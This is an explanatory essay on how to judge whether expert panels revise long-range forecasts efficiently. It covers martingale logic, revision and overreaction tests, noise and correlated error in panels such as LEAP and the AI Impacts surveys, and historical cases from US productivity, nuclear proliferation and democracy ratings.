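Suppose an economist forecasts that AI will assist 40% of working hours in 2040, and privately expects to say 50% next October. Then 40% isn't her best forecast, because whatever makes her expect to raise it is something she already knows. She should say 50% now. In general:

expected next forecast = present forecast

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. Her next revision may be large, but she can't know its direction in advance. The possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out.

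A panel's forecast for 2040 should change only when AI use grows faster or slower than the panel expected, so steady growth alone should not move it. If a panel raises its 2040 forecast by three points every October, either growth exceeds its members' expectations every year or they are slow to say what they think.

The property doesn't require equal numbers of rises and falls. For example, an expert who sees a 5% chance each year that some government will ban the training of very large AI systems gives 54% for a ban by the end of 2040. If a year passes without a ban, her answer falls to 51%. If a ban comes, it rises to 100%. The average of these two answers, weighted 95 to 5, is 54%. The most likely record is therefore a long run of small falls, which is rational because the property concerns the average over all possible histories and a panel records only one.

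The same goes for forecast dates. Her average date for the ban is 2045. After a year without one it becomes 2046, but if the ban comes at once it becomes 2026, and 0.95 × 2046 + 0.05 × 2026 = 2045. (Medians follow the rule only roughly, and most panels publish medians.)

### Does one revision predict the next?

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether forecasters use all the information in their own past forecasts. If they do, a revision tells us nothing about the one after it. The usual way to check is to fit a line through pairs of successive revisions to the same target:

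revision = *a* + *b* × previous revision + error

For a good forecaster, *b* is zero. The self-anchoring expert whose revisions were 6, 4.2 and 2.9 points has a *b* of 0.7. Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests. In an earlier paper, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (1984), Nordhaus and Durlauf studied about 1,200 forecast adjustments made between 1978 and 1982. They found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, as they might if they disliked large, sudden changes that would make them look inconsistent.

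Whether revisions appear inefficient can depend on the statistical test. Revisions that overlap in time are often correlated even when the forecasts are efficient. The Bank of England paper *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts* found no significant inefficiency in revisions to UK inflation forecasts once its tests allowed for this correlation.

Imprecise answers push *b* the other way. Suppose an expert's real view stays at 20%, but she answers 20%, 26% and 20% because she is imprecise, so her revisions are +6 and −6. If answers vary only through independent random error, the correlation between successive revisions is −0.5, because an error that raises one revision lowers the next by the same amount. A panel whose members are both imprecise and self-anchoring could therefore have a *b* of zero and pass the test. Running the test on both individual answers and the panel's average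 would help to expose this, because averaging removes most of the independent error but leaves the self-anchoring.

A bigger obstacle is the small number of revisions. As Clements and colleagues describe, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters collects forecasts for the current quarter and each of the next four, which gives up to four revisions per target and a new target every three months. A LEAP question with three annual readings gives two revisions, or one pair. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) showed that pooling several targets makes the test more powerful when each has only a few forecasts. Fifty questions with three readings each would give 50 pairs per member. But members' forecasts on many of those questions would respond to the same news about AI, so the pairs would carry less information than 50 independent ones.

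### Do forecasts stop short?

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed a test that uses outcomes as well as revisions:

outcome − present forecast = *a* + *b* × (present forecast − previous forecast) + error

If *b* is positive, forecasts have tended to move in the right direction but not far enough; if it is negative, they have moved too far. Coibion and Gorodnichenko apply this to the average forecast, which can move too little even when no individual forecast does.

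For example, 300 experts forecast 20%, and then a study appears that justifies 40%. By the next wave, 120 of them have read it and say 40%, while the other 180 repeat 20%. The average rises 8 points to 28%, which is still 12 points short of 40%, so *b* is 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5. In this simple case, *b* equals the share of experts who missed the news divided by the share who absorbed it. An analyst who knew *b* was 1.5 could add 1.5 × 8, or 12 points, to the average and recover the 40% straight away.

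Real estimates are smaller. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson applied the test to forecasts of the three-month US Treasury bill rate from 1981 to 2019 in *Learning About the Long Run* (2021). For forecasts three quarters ahead, *b* was 0.62, so when the average forecast rose by one point, it was typically still 0.62 points too low. When they pooled the individual forecasts instead of averaging them, *b* was only 0.29. The average seems to adjust slowly partly because forecasters update at different times.

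They found the opposite in the US Congressional Budget Office's long-range forecasts of economic growth. Four years ahead, *b* was −1.63. When the office raised its forecast by one point, growth typically came in 1.63 points below the new forecast. That was also below the old forecast, so the office would have done better not to revise it.

The change of sign is a problem for a panel on AI. LEAP will be able to estimate *b* for questions about 2026 and 2027, whose outcomes arrive during the project, but it can't do so for 2040 until that year. If experts revise too slowly on next year's benchmark scores, scaling up their 2040 forecasts to compensate could make them worse. The growth forecasts were roughly right one and two years ahead but showed overreaction at four and five.

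### Do people change their minds too much?

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be learning something. They measure how much a probability *p* moves and how much uncertainty it loses:

movement = sum of (new *p* − old *p*)²

uncertainty = *p* × (1 − *p*)

Uncertainty is greatest for a forecast of 50%, at 0.25, and is zero at 0% and 100%. If a forecaster follows the rules of probability, the expected movement in their forecasts equals the expected fall in their uncertainty.

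Two coin tosses show why. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50%, then goes to 0% or 100% after the second toss, and total movement is 0.3125 either way. The first coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

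Now take an expert who gives the chance of some event as 30%, 50%, 30% and 50% in four successive waves.

| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| 50% to 30% | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0 |
| 30% to 50% | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.16 |

She has changed her mind three times and is less certain than when she began. The excess for a single step simplifies to (2 × old *p* − 1) × (old *p* − new *p*), which is zero in the middle row because the old *p* there is 50%. The test detects only a habit of drifting back towards 50%, so it can't flag any move that starts there.

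Her sequence looks foolish but proves little, because the rule holds only on average, and half of the coin games also have more movement than 0.1875. The 2019 working-paper version of the study gives a formula for how much movement makes a single sequence suspicious. For someone who starts at 30%, the limit is about 2.5, which a rational person will exceed at most 5% of the time. At 0.04 per step, our expert would need 62 changes of 20 points, or 63 annual waves, to reach it. The limit is conservative, and the true one is probably much lower, but not low enough to be useful for a panel with three or four readings. No single sequence can show that someone moved too little, either. The expert who lowers her estimate of a ban by three points a year is right to do so, even though her sequence has hardly any movement.

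The test becomes useful with many sequences. Analysts calculate the excess for every step by every person, average it, and compare the average with its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin advise doing so only when total movement is at least 3. They applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than expected. Movement in sports betting markets was within 5% of the expected amount.

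Random error inflates the sum of squared revisions because every careless answer looks like a change of mind. Each wave adds twice the variance of the error. If members' answers are typically off by 5 percentage points, that is 2 × 0.05², or 0.005 per wave, while a real change of 5 points adds only 0.0025. In a panel on slow change, where real revisions are small, noise could easily make up most of the total.

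*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. When change is slow, a typical year of news about AI at work is weak evidence, so experts may revise their estimates too much in ordinary years and too little after a real breakthrough. An analyst who pooled all the years could find no excess revision, because the two errors would cancel.

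The test must be modified for questions about dates or amounts. A change of 20 points in a probability is always large, but a change of 20 in a forecast quantity may be small or large, depending on how uncertain the forecaster was. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of expected values is suspicious unless we know something about that uncertainty. If we do, the average squared change in the expected value should equal the average fall in the forecast's variance.

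LEAP's quantiles measure each expert's uncertainty. Suppose an expert's figures for work hours in 2030 match the panel medians: 9%, 18% and 28%. If her beliefs are roughly bell-shaped, her standard deviation is 14.1 points and her variance is 198. If experts like her typically revise by 6 points, their average variance should fall by 36, to 162, and the gap between their outer figures should shrink from 19 points to about 17. A panel whose forecasts kept moving while the gap stayed at 19 would be moving too much. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024), in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, found strong evidence that professional forecasters' stated uncertainty does shrink as the target date approaches, as it should.

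### Rational people can fail

All of these tests assume that forecasters already know how the world works and are only waiting for news. Farmer and colleagues argue that this assumption is far too demanding, because forecasters have to learn this from the same data they are trying to forecast, which takes a very long time for slow processes.

Farmer and colleagues' main example is the Treasury bill rate, which they treat as the sum of a part whose changes last and a part that returns to normal. A forecaster who sees the rate rise doesn't know how much of the rise will last, and she can learn little about this from quarter-to-quarter changes. The researchers simulated forecasters who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires and who start in 1951 believing that rises fade fairly quickly. That belief was reasonable, because the United States had spent most of its history on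 a gold or silver standard, under which rates were stable. Rates then rose for two decades and fell for three. The simulated forecasters kept being surprised in the same direction, and their forecasts failed the tests in much the same way as the real ones.

They then ran 500 simulations in which they knew the truth. For forecasts three quarters ahead, the Coibion–Gorodnichenko *b* averaged 0.41 when the learners started out underestimating how long changes last, 0.01 when they started with the right estimate, and −0.53 when they started out overestimating it. After almost 70 simulated years, the learners who had started too low were still far from the truth.

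Something similar could easily happen with AI at work. Suppose an expert sees two possible futures. In one, use levels off and AI assists with 25% of work hours in 2040. In the other, use keeps growing and the share reaches 60%. In 2026 she gives the second a 20% chance, so her forecast is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 60, or 32%. If use is going to level off, there is a one-in-three chance each year that this becomes obvious. Each year that use keeps growing therefore multiplies her odds for the 60% future by 1.5.

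| Year | Chance of the 60% future | Forecast for 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | 32.0% |
| 2027 | 27% | 34.5% |
| 2028 | 36% | 37.6% |
| 2029 | 46% | 41.0% |
| 2030 | 56% | 44.6% |

The expert raises her forecast four years in a row without making a mistake. Each year there is a real chance that it will drop to 25%, but it never does. Her record looks just like that of someone who is slow to admit a change of mind.

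Farmer and colleagues searched for the starting beliefs that best reproduced the forecasters' failures, so their match shows only that rational learning could explain the record. They say that people learn quickly about things that fluctuate briefly or repeat often, such as the weather, which suggests a way to tell slow learning from self-anchoring. A self-anchoring expert should cling to her old answers on every kind of question, including familiar ones like next year's hiring at her own firm. If her revisions are unpredictable there and drift only on the 2040 questions, slow learning is the more likely explanation.

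### How much would answers move if nothing had happened?

Psychologists measure a questionnaire's *test-retest reliability* by giving it to the same people twice, a short time apart, and correlating the answers. A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance in people's answers persists and 20% is chance.

Reliable answers can still produce unreliable revisions, because subtracting one answer from another removes most of what is stable and keeps the errors from both. If the spread of answers is the same in each wave, then:

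reliability of revisions = (reliability of answers − correlation between waves) ÷ (1 − correlation between waves)

If answers have a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.7 with answers given a year later, the revisions have a reliability of only (0.8 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7), or one-third. An analyst who asks the members with the biggest revisions what they have noticed would mostly be studying errors.

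LEAP's repeated question shows how large the problem may be. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't give the spread of individual revisions, but it reports that 74% of participants moved by less than one level on Silver's scale. If revisions are normally distributed, 74% of them lie within 1.13 standard deviations of the mean, which gives a rough estimate of 0.9 levels for the standard deviation, σ. On the same assumption, the 15% who rose by more than a level and the 11% who fell by more than a level imply an average rise of only 0.08, close to the public's 0.07 and well below the experts' 0.20. The percentages may therefore include the public, and the experts' own spread could be different.

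If σ is 0.9, the average squared revision is about 0.8, so by the rule for expected values the average expert's variance should have fallen by 0.8 in nine months. In Wave 8, experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Depending on how they spread the remaining 30% over lower levels, this combined forecast has a variance of between 1 and 1.5, some of which is disagreement between experts rather than individual uncertainty. If disagreement accounts for half, the average expert's variance is now about 0.6 and would have had to be 1.4 in 2025. It is hard to believe that experts lost more than half of their uncertainty about 2040 in that time, so random error is a likelier source of much of the movement.

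To estimate how much of the revision is noise, the institute could ask 150 members the same question again three weeks later. If the three-week revisions had a standard deviation of 0.6, noise would account for 0.36 of the 0.81 variance in the nine-month revisions, or 44%. Three weeks is a compromise, because members who remember their first answers will seem too consistent, but a longer wait would give real news time to change their answers.

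### Why a large panel may not help

Noise in individual answers would matter little if it cancelled out in the average. With *n* independent errors, the standard error of the average revision is σ ÷ √*n*, which is 0.06 for σ = 0.9 and 200 experts. (At most 60 of the 264 matched experts and superforecasters were superforecasters, so there were at least about 200 experts.) The experts' rise of 0.20 is more than three standard errors, which researchers would normally consider convincing.

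However, members of an expert panel don't make independent errors. They all see the same form, read the same newspapers and answer within the same three weeks. If a dazzling product launch has put everyone in an excitable mood, the average absorbs the mood in full. Let ρ be the correlation between two members' errors. Then:

variance of the average revision = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) ÷ *n*

With 200 experts and a ρ of just 0.05, the standard error is 0.21 instead of 0.06. The rise of 0.20 is then less than one standard error and could be due to the experts' mood that month.

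| Experts | Independent errors | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

As the panel grows, the standard error falls toward σ × √ρ but never below it. With ρ at 0.05, 200 experts give about the same precision as 18 independent ones, and no panel, however large, can be more precise than 20 independent experts. An institute with spare money should spend it on more waves or better questions.

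Nobody knows what ρ is for LEAP, and it can't be estimated from one repeated question. A shared error moves everyone equally, so it leaves the spread of the revisions unchanged and can't be told apart from a real change of opinion in those data. To estimate ρ, the institute could survey a random half of the panel four weeks after the other half. Over many questions, differences between the halves beyond sampling error would come mostly from passing moods and headlines.

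Members' estimates can also shift together for good reasons. If a reliable study convinces all of them that AI is spreading faster than they thought, their revisions are real but highly correlated. The formula requires the correlation between errors, not between revisions. Separating shared error from a real change of view requires members' explanations, or a later wave that shows whether the shift lasted.

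Comparing two groups avoids part of the problem, because a mood that affects both equally cancels out. The superforecasters' figure rose by 0.39, 0.19 more than the experts'. Even if the remaining errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.13, so the gap is suggestive at best.

### What a few waves can show

The AI Impacts surveys put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2061, 2059, 2047 and then 2042. All three revisions moved the date earlier. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

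None of the three tests is much use on these dates. Three revisions make only two pairs, and a line fits any two points exactly, so Nordhaus's *b* would mean nothing. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test requires an outcome, and HLMI hasn't arrived. Augenblick and Rabin's test requires probabilities, which AI Impacts could supply by reading the chance of HLMI by 2050 from each survey's curve. If these were 42%, 43%, 54% and 60%, total movement would be 0.016, and it would take about 190 independent series with that much movement to reach the recommended minimum of 3. Each survey also questioned new people, whereas all three tests are designed for people revising their own forecasts.

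The size of the shifts is more informative, but it again depends on shared error. Suppose researchers' individual dates have a standard deviation of 40 years. If their errors were independent, the five-year shift between 2023 and 2024 would be about four standard errors, because the samples are so large. If their errors had a correlation (ρ) of only 0.01, each survey's date would have a standard error of about 4 years, and the difference between two surveys would have a standard error of almost 6. The five-year shift would then be less than one standard error, while the 12- or 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 would still be about two. This calculation is crude because AI Impacts averages curves rather than dates, but it suggests that the larger shift is probably real and that the latest one needs confirmation.

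More waves help where more people can't, provided each wave's shared error is new. If LEAP repeated its question about AI's importance every year, with σ at 0.9 and ρ at 0.05, each wave's average would carry a shared error of about 0.14 levels. Opinion that moved steadily would have to move at least this fast for the change to reach two standard errors:

| Annual waves | Smallest detectable trend, in levels per year |
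|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.03 |

The experts' shift of 0.20 in nine months is equivalent to about 0.27 a year. Two waves can't establish a trend of that size, but three could if it continued. A drift of 0.05 a year would add up to most of a level by 2040. Detecting it would take about eight annual waves, and LEAP currently plans to run for at least three years. Even eight waves would be too few if a mood lasted longer than the gap between surveys. Five years of enthusiasm, for example, would produce a smooth and statistically significant rise, and researchers could only tell from later years that enthusiasm had caused it.

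## Have experts noticed other slow shifts in time?

For some slow shifts outside AI, enough time has passed to check whether experts noticed them. For example, economists broadly agree on when US productivity growth changed pace, so comparing those dates with the estimates forecasters published at the time shows how long they took to notice. In the cases below, experts were sometimes years late and sometimes years early, and in one case researchers still dispute whether the shift that experts reported took place.

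### US productivity: about five years late

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 3% a year in the United States until the mid-1960s, slowed to about 1.5% in the 1970s, and returned to nearly 3% in the late 1990s. Economists now date the start of the recovery to about 1995.

Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the long-run estimates that the Congressional Budget Office, the president's Council of Economic Advisers and the Survey of Professional Forecasters published each January or February.

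| Estimated long-run growth (% a year) | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Simple rule, data available at the time | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
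| Simple rule, data as later revised | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

All three forecasts were slightly lower or unchanged in 1997, two years after growth sped up. They jumped in 2000, about five years after the shift.

The main difficulty was noise. Productivity growth typically swings from year to year by about as much as the trend itself shifted, so one strong year says little. Edge and colleagues describe how a sensible forecaster could respond with a one-line rule, a simple form of the Kalman filter, which is a standard method for separating a trend from short-lived fluctuations:

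new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

Someone who believes the trend is 1.5% and then sees growth of 3% raises her estimate only to 1.67%. If growth stays at exactly 3%, she reaches 2.2% after five years and needs almost six years to close half the gap.

This rule tracks the real forecasters very closely, including the survey's dips in 1997 and 2002. The match is more convincing because Edge and colleagues took the 0.115 from an earlier study of economic growth rather than choosing it to fit the forecasts. The match also means that the forecasters' wider knowledge, such as what they knew about computers and the internet, had little visible effect on their answers, and that anyone with the published productivity figures and a calculator could have done about as well.

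The published figures were also wrong. In early 1997 official data put growth in 1996 at 0.7%, but by early 2000 they put it at 2.7%. The last two rows of the table help separate this problem from the noise. With the revised data, the rule gives 1.7% in 1995 and still only 1.9% in 2000. Better statistics would therefore have raised the estimates from the start and avoided most of the sudden jump. But they would not have helped anyone see the acceleration much sooner, because the noise would have remained.

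Some of the jump in 2000 came from a change in how the government measures output, not from forecasters changing their minds about the economy. The change, made in late 1999, raised measured growth for past years too. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asked its members how much this had affected their long-run estimates, and the average answer was about 0.2 percentage points, a little under a third of the 0.7-point rise in the survey's estimate that winter. Few panels ask this question when a statistic changes, though it took the survey almost no effort.

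Economists took about as long to recognize the 1970s slowdown. The Council of Economic Advisers put long-run growth at 2.8% in 1971, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Edge and colleagues conclude that economists needed about five years to appreciate the slowdown's full size.

Forecasters also missed the end of the 1990s productivity boom. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* tracks the Survey of Professional Forecasters' median forecast of average productivity growth over the next ten years. The forecast stayed at 1.5% from 1992 to 1998, but actual growth in the decade after each forecast was 2.1–2.7%. By 2004, just as the boom was ending, the forecast had risen to 2.5%, but growth over the next decade was 1.3%. The forecast had fallen to 1.3% by 2023 and was back up to 1.8% in early 2026. Nobody knows yet whether the latest rise is late,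 early or mistaken.

Slow recognition of a shift can change its effects. Edge and colleagues simulated an economy in which productivity growth rises permanently. When everyone recognises this immediately, interest rates rise, and employment and investment fall sharply. When people learn gradually, employment and investment boom for a long time, which is much closer to what happened in the late 1990s. If the simulation is right, earlier warnings from forecasters might have changed the events they were trying to forecast.

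### Social scientists against simple models

A one-line rule that matches professional economists might also match other experts. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023) tested this in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. It gave teams of researchers monthly US data from January 2017 to March 2020 on twelve subjects, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each main party, and racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast some or all of these series for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. Six months later, the organisers supplied the new data and held a second tournament for the remaining six months, with 120 new and returning teams.

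The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with three simple methods: assume the historical average, assume random steps from the latest value, or extend a straight line. They also asked 802 members of the public to forecast from the same data.

The researchers beat all three methods on only one of the twelve subjects in the first tournament, open bias about women and careers, and on five in the second. Their overall accuracy in the first tournament did not differ significantly from the public's. They did better than the public on four subjects, but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction.

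Teams revised 180 of their 356 original forecasts, and the revised forecasts were considerably more accurate. However, newcomers who entered in November were just as accurate as the teams that had updated. The improvement came from six more months of data, not from having forecast before or thinking about earlier mistakes, so in this study a new sample would have been as accurate as a returning panel.

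The teams also had trouble telling a lasting change from a temporary one. The pandemic pushed many of the series away from their usual levels in the first six months, and they then began to return. In the first tournament, the teams' average error was larger for the first six months than for the last six, even though forecasts are usually less accurate further into the future. Many teams had started from the last few figures before the pandemic and expected little change, so their errors were large during the disruption and shrank as it faded.

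Racial bias was a partial exception. In May 2020 the teams overestimated how much bias against Black Americans there would be over the next year. George Floyd was killed later that month, and the organisers cautiously suggest that the protests that followed changed attitudes. By November the teams had seen some of this change in the data, and their errors in forecasting openly expressed bias were less than half as large as those of any of the simple methods. Apparently the teams understood what sort of change was happening, which the simple methods could not take into account.

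These tournaments are weak evidence about slow change because they covered a single year dominated by a sudden shock. They also measured whether forecasts were accurate, not whether anyone noticed a gradual shift before others did. More accurate teams tended to use simpler models and to include people who had published on the subject, but these effects were small. The teams' confidence in their forecasts did not predict accuracy.

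### Nuclear weapons: early, but only for specialists

The best case for early warning comes from questions that looked much further ahead. In 1988 and 1997 Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, asked people for the probability that certain countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these questions resolved in 2022.

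Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, chose these subjects because change in them is rare but not too rare. They left out countries such as Iceland, whose chance of building a nuclear bomb was close to zero. Of the 42 nuclear questions (21 in each of two years), five had a positive answer within 25 years. Those five concerned India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which first tested one in 2006.

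They scored the forecasts by squared error, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

| Average score | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| The average frequency for every question | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |

The last row is a demanding comparison, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often changes would happen. Both groups beat it on both subjects. The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons came mainly from telling likely countries from unlikely ones. All forecasters overestimated the overall risk, but specialists overestimated it less. On borders, specialists were no better than anyone else, forecasts were too low on average, and accuracy fell 2.5 times as fast with longer time horizons.

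Specialists may have done better on nuclear weapons because there are signs years before a country builds them, such as reactors, enrichment plants and a hostile neighbour, and specialists know how to interpret these. Border changes depend more on wars and political collapses, which can come quickly. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not test it.

The samples were very small, with only four nuclear specialists among the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 among 34 in 1997. A single different outcome could therefore change the results a great deal. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war before 2022. The probability scale was also too coarse. It used steps of 10 points, and 65% of all answers were zero.

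Each person answered only once, so the study has no revised answers. It shows that some experts can foresee a slow development at least ten years ahead, but not that a panel's changes of mind would have revealed it.

### Is democracy declining, or are experts getting stricter?

Researchers could compare productivity forecasts with figures that were eventually corrected, but for democracy the experts' ratings are the main measurement. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) finds that the average person in the world now lives with about as much democracy as in 1978, and that most of the gains since the mid-1970s have been lost.

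*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) examines whether the decline in expert ratings of democracy also appears in indicators that need little judgement. Its index averages facts such as whether the ruling party lost the last election, the winner's share of the vote, whether several parties could compete, and whether the constitution limits a leader's terms. Indices based on expert ratings have declined modestly since 2000, but Little and Meng's index mostly continued to rise slowly and was close to its highest level in 2020. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their permitted terms 234 times and tried to stay on in 60 of those cases, with no clear trend.

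Little and Meng see two possible explanations. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that simple facts don't capture, or the experts may have become stricter. They express the second possibility as:

change in average rating = real change in democracy + change in the experts' shared bias

If every expert reads more and more articles about democratic decline, each might give a country a slightly lower score than she would have given for the same conditions ten years ago. V-Dem's adjustments for strict and lenient raters wouldn't remove this shift, because they assume each expert's standards stay the same over time. Adding more experts wouldn't remove it either.

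Little and Meng's evidence is more mixed than their headline finding. The number of journalists in prison has risen since about 2000, while the number murdered has fallen since about 2008. When they weight countries by population, their index also drops from about 2018, although that depends heavily on India and China, the two most populous countries. Their index ends in 2020, so it can't show what has happened since.

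Election results are also an imperfect test, because a government can take control of courts and television stations years before it benefits at the polls. Little and Meng reply that such measures are meant to win elections, so any widespread decline should eventually appear in the results. That is reasonable, but "eventually" could mean a decade. If good experts lowered their ratings during that time while the election figures stayed flat, their early detection would look the same as growing bias.

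V-Dem's researchers responded first in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) and then with an experiment, reported in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025). For the experiment, they surveyed 334 of the experts who rate countries for V-Dem, about a fifth of those active in 2024. Among the respondents, 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide, and those who were gloomier about the world also tended to be gloomier about their own country.

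To test whether the first belief causes the second, Marquardt and colleagues asked a random half of the experts about the world before asking about their own country, and asked the other half in the opposite order. On a scale from 0 (large decline) to 1 (large increase), the first group rated the trend in their own country's democracy at 0.31 and the second at 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers also asked about the quality of local restaurants, which has nothing to do with democracy. There the difference was significant, at 0.63 against 0.71. They conclude that thinking about the world's troubles can make experts gloomier in general, but doesn't affect judgements in their own field.

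The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. The margin of error for the democracy question runs from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so the effect could be as large as the 0.08 fall found for restaurants. More importantly, answering one question first is a much weaker influence than ten years of headlines, and both groups had read the same headlines, so comparing them can't show what effect the headlines had.

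Marquardt and colleagues' second test is more informative because it uses the ratings experts had actually given. It compares each expert's opinion of recent trends with the change in their ratings of their main country between 2012 and 2023. On a scale from −1 to 1, that change differed by 0.09 between experts with the most pessimistic and most optimistic views of the world, and by 0.16 between those with the most pessimistic and most optimistic views of their own country. Differences between countries and between questions mattered far more than either opinion. This suggests that experts mostly rate what they see locally, and that any bias from pessimism about the world is small. But the average fall in ratings across the world, counting every country equally, is also small, so even a small bias could account for some of it.

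The critics also suggested that many of the raters live in the United States and read the same American news. Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, replies that most analysts at Freedom House, another organisation that rates democracies, work outside the United States. In a later article, Little and Meng (2024), *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, note that everyone in the debate agrees that democracy is declining in at least some countries. They disagree about the world average in the 2010s. The evidence doesn't yet show whether the experts saw a slow change before it appeared in the facts or raised a false alarm.

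### One country, rated again and again

Since 2017, a group of political scientists called Bright Line Watch has asked experts to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports the 29th survey, which 568 political scientists answered in July 2026.

| Survey | Experts' average rating |
|---|---|
| October 2020 (lowest of Donald Trump's first term) | 61 |
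| November 2021 (lowest of Joe Biden's term) | 66 |
| November 2024 | 67 |
| February 2025 | 55 |
| April 2025 | 53 |
| September 2025 | 54 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 58 |
| February–March 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 60 |

The rating fell by 12 points within weeks of Trump's return to office in January 2025. V-Dem's score for the United States also fell to its lowest since 1965, according to the Pew Research Center, but that score covers all of 2025. A survey repeated every few months can therefore show a change long before an annual index is complete. This change was fast and had an obvious starting date, though, so we can't infer much from it about how well the same experts would notice a gradual one.

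Bright Line Watch makes its figures easier to interpret in two ways. Experts also rate other countries and imaginary ones, as V-Dem's do, so readers can see that 60 is the rating experts recently gave Mexico, and that an imaginary illiberal democracy gets 47. The organisation also tracks how the experts' predictions turn out. They have predicted more bad events than happened, so it adjusts their forecasts before publishing comparisons. The ratings can't be checked this way because there is no outcome to compare them with.

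The same survey shows why researchers who want to know when a slow change began need ratings collected at the time. Members of the public rated US democracy in past years from memory. Democrats now give 2024 a rating of 52, but their average rating during that year was 62. They currently rate US democracy at 50, so their memories suggest a fall of only 2 points since 2024, while their ratings from the time show a fall of 12. By contrast, they now remember Trump's first term more favourably than they rated it then.

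### Early, simultaneous and late

| Shift | When it happened | When experts' answers reflected it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown in US productivity | Early 1970s | In steps from 1974 to 1979 | About five years late |
| Speed-up in US productivity | About 1995 | Mostly in 2000 | About five years late |
| End of that speed-up | About 2004 | Some time after their 2004 peak | Late |
| US racial attitudes | Mid-2020 | By November 2020, once new data arrived | Up to six months late |
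| Ratings of US democracy | Early 2025 | February 2025 | Simultaneous |
| New nuclear powers | 1998 and 2006 | Specialists' forecasts in 1988 and 1997 | Early |
| World average of democracy | Disputed | During the 2010s | Early, or a false alarm |

It is harder to tell whether experts noticed shifts in time from Japan's national surveys of science and technology, which go back to 1971. Experts estimate when particular technologies will arrive, and later reviews check which forecasts came true. This measures the forecasts' accuracy, but not how long experts took to notice a change. To measure that delay, a researcher would have to follow one technology through successive surveys, find when its expected date started to move, and compare that with when progress actually changed. Asking when a technology will arrive also raises Gordon and Helmer's problem of dating something that develops gradually.

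The clearest cases of experts noticing a shift late all concern a national average that jumps around from year to year. The experts learned about that average mainly from the same official statistics, including the mistaken ones of 1997. In the case that experts noticed early, by contrast, specialists could look at individual countries and knew things that no official series contained.

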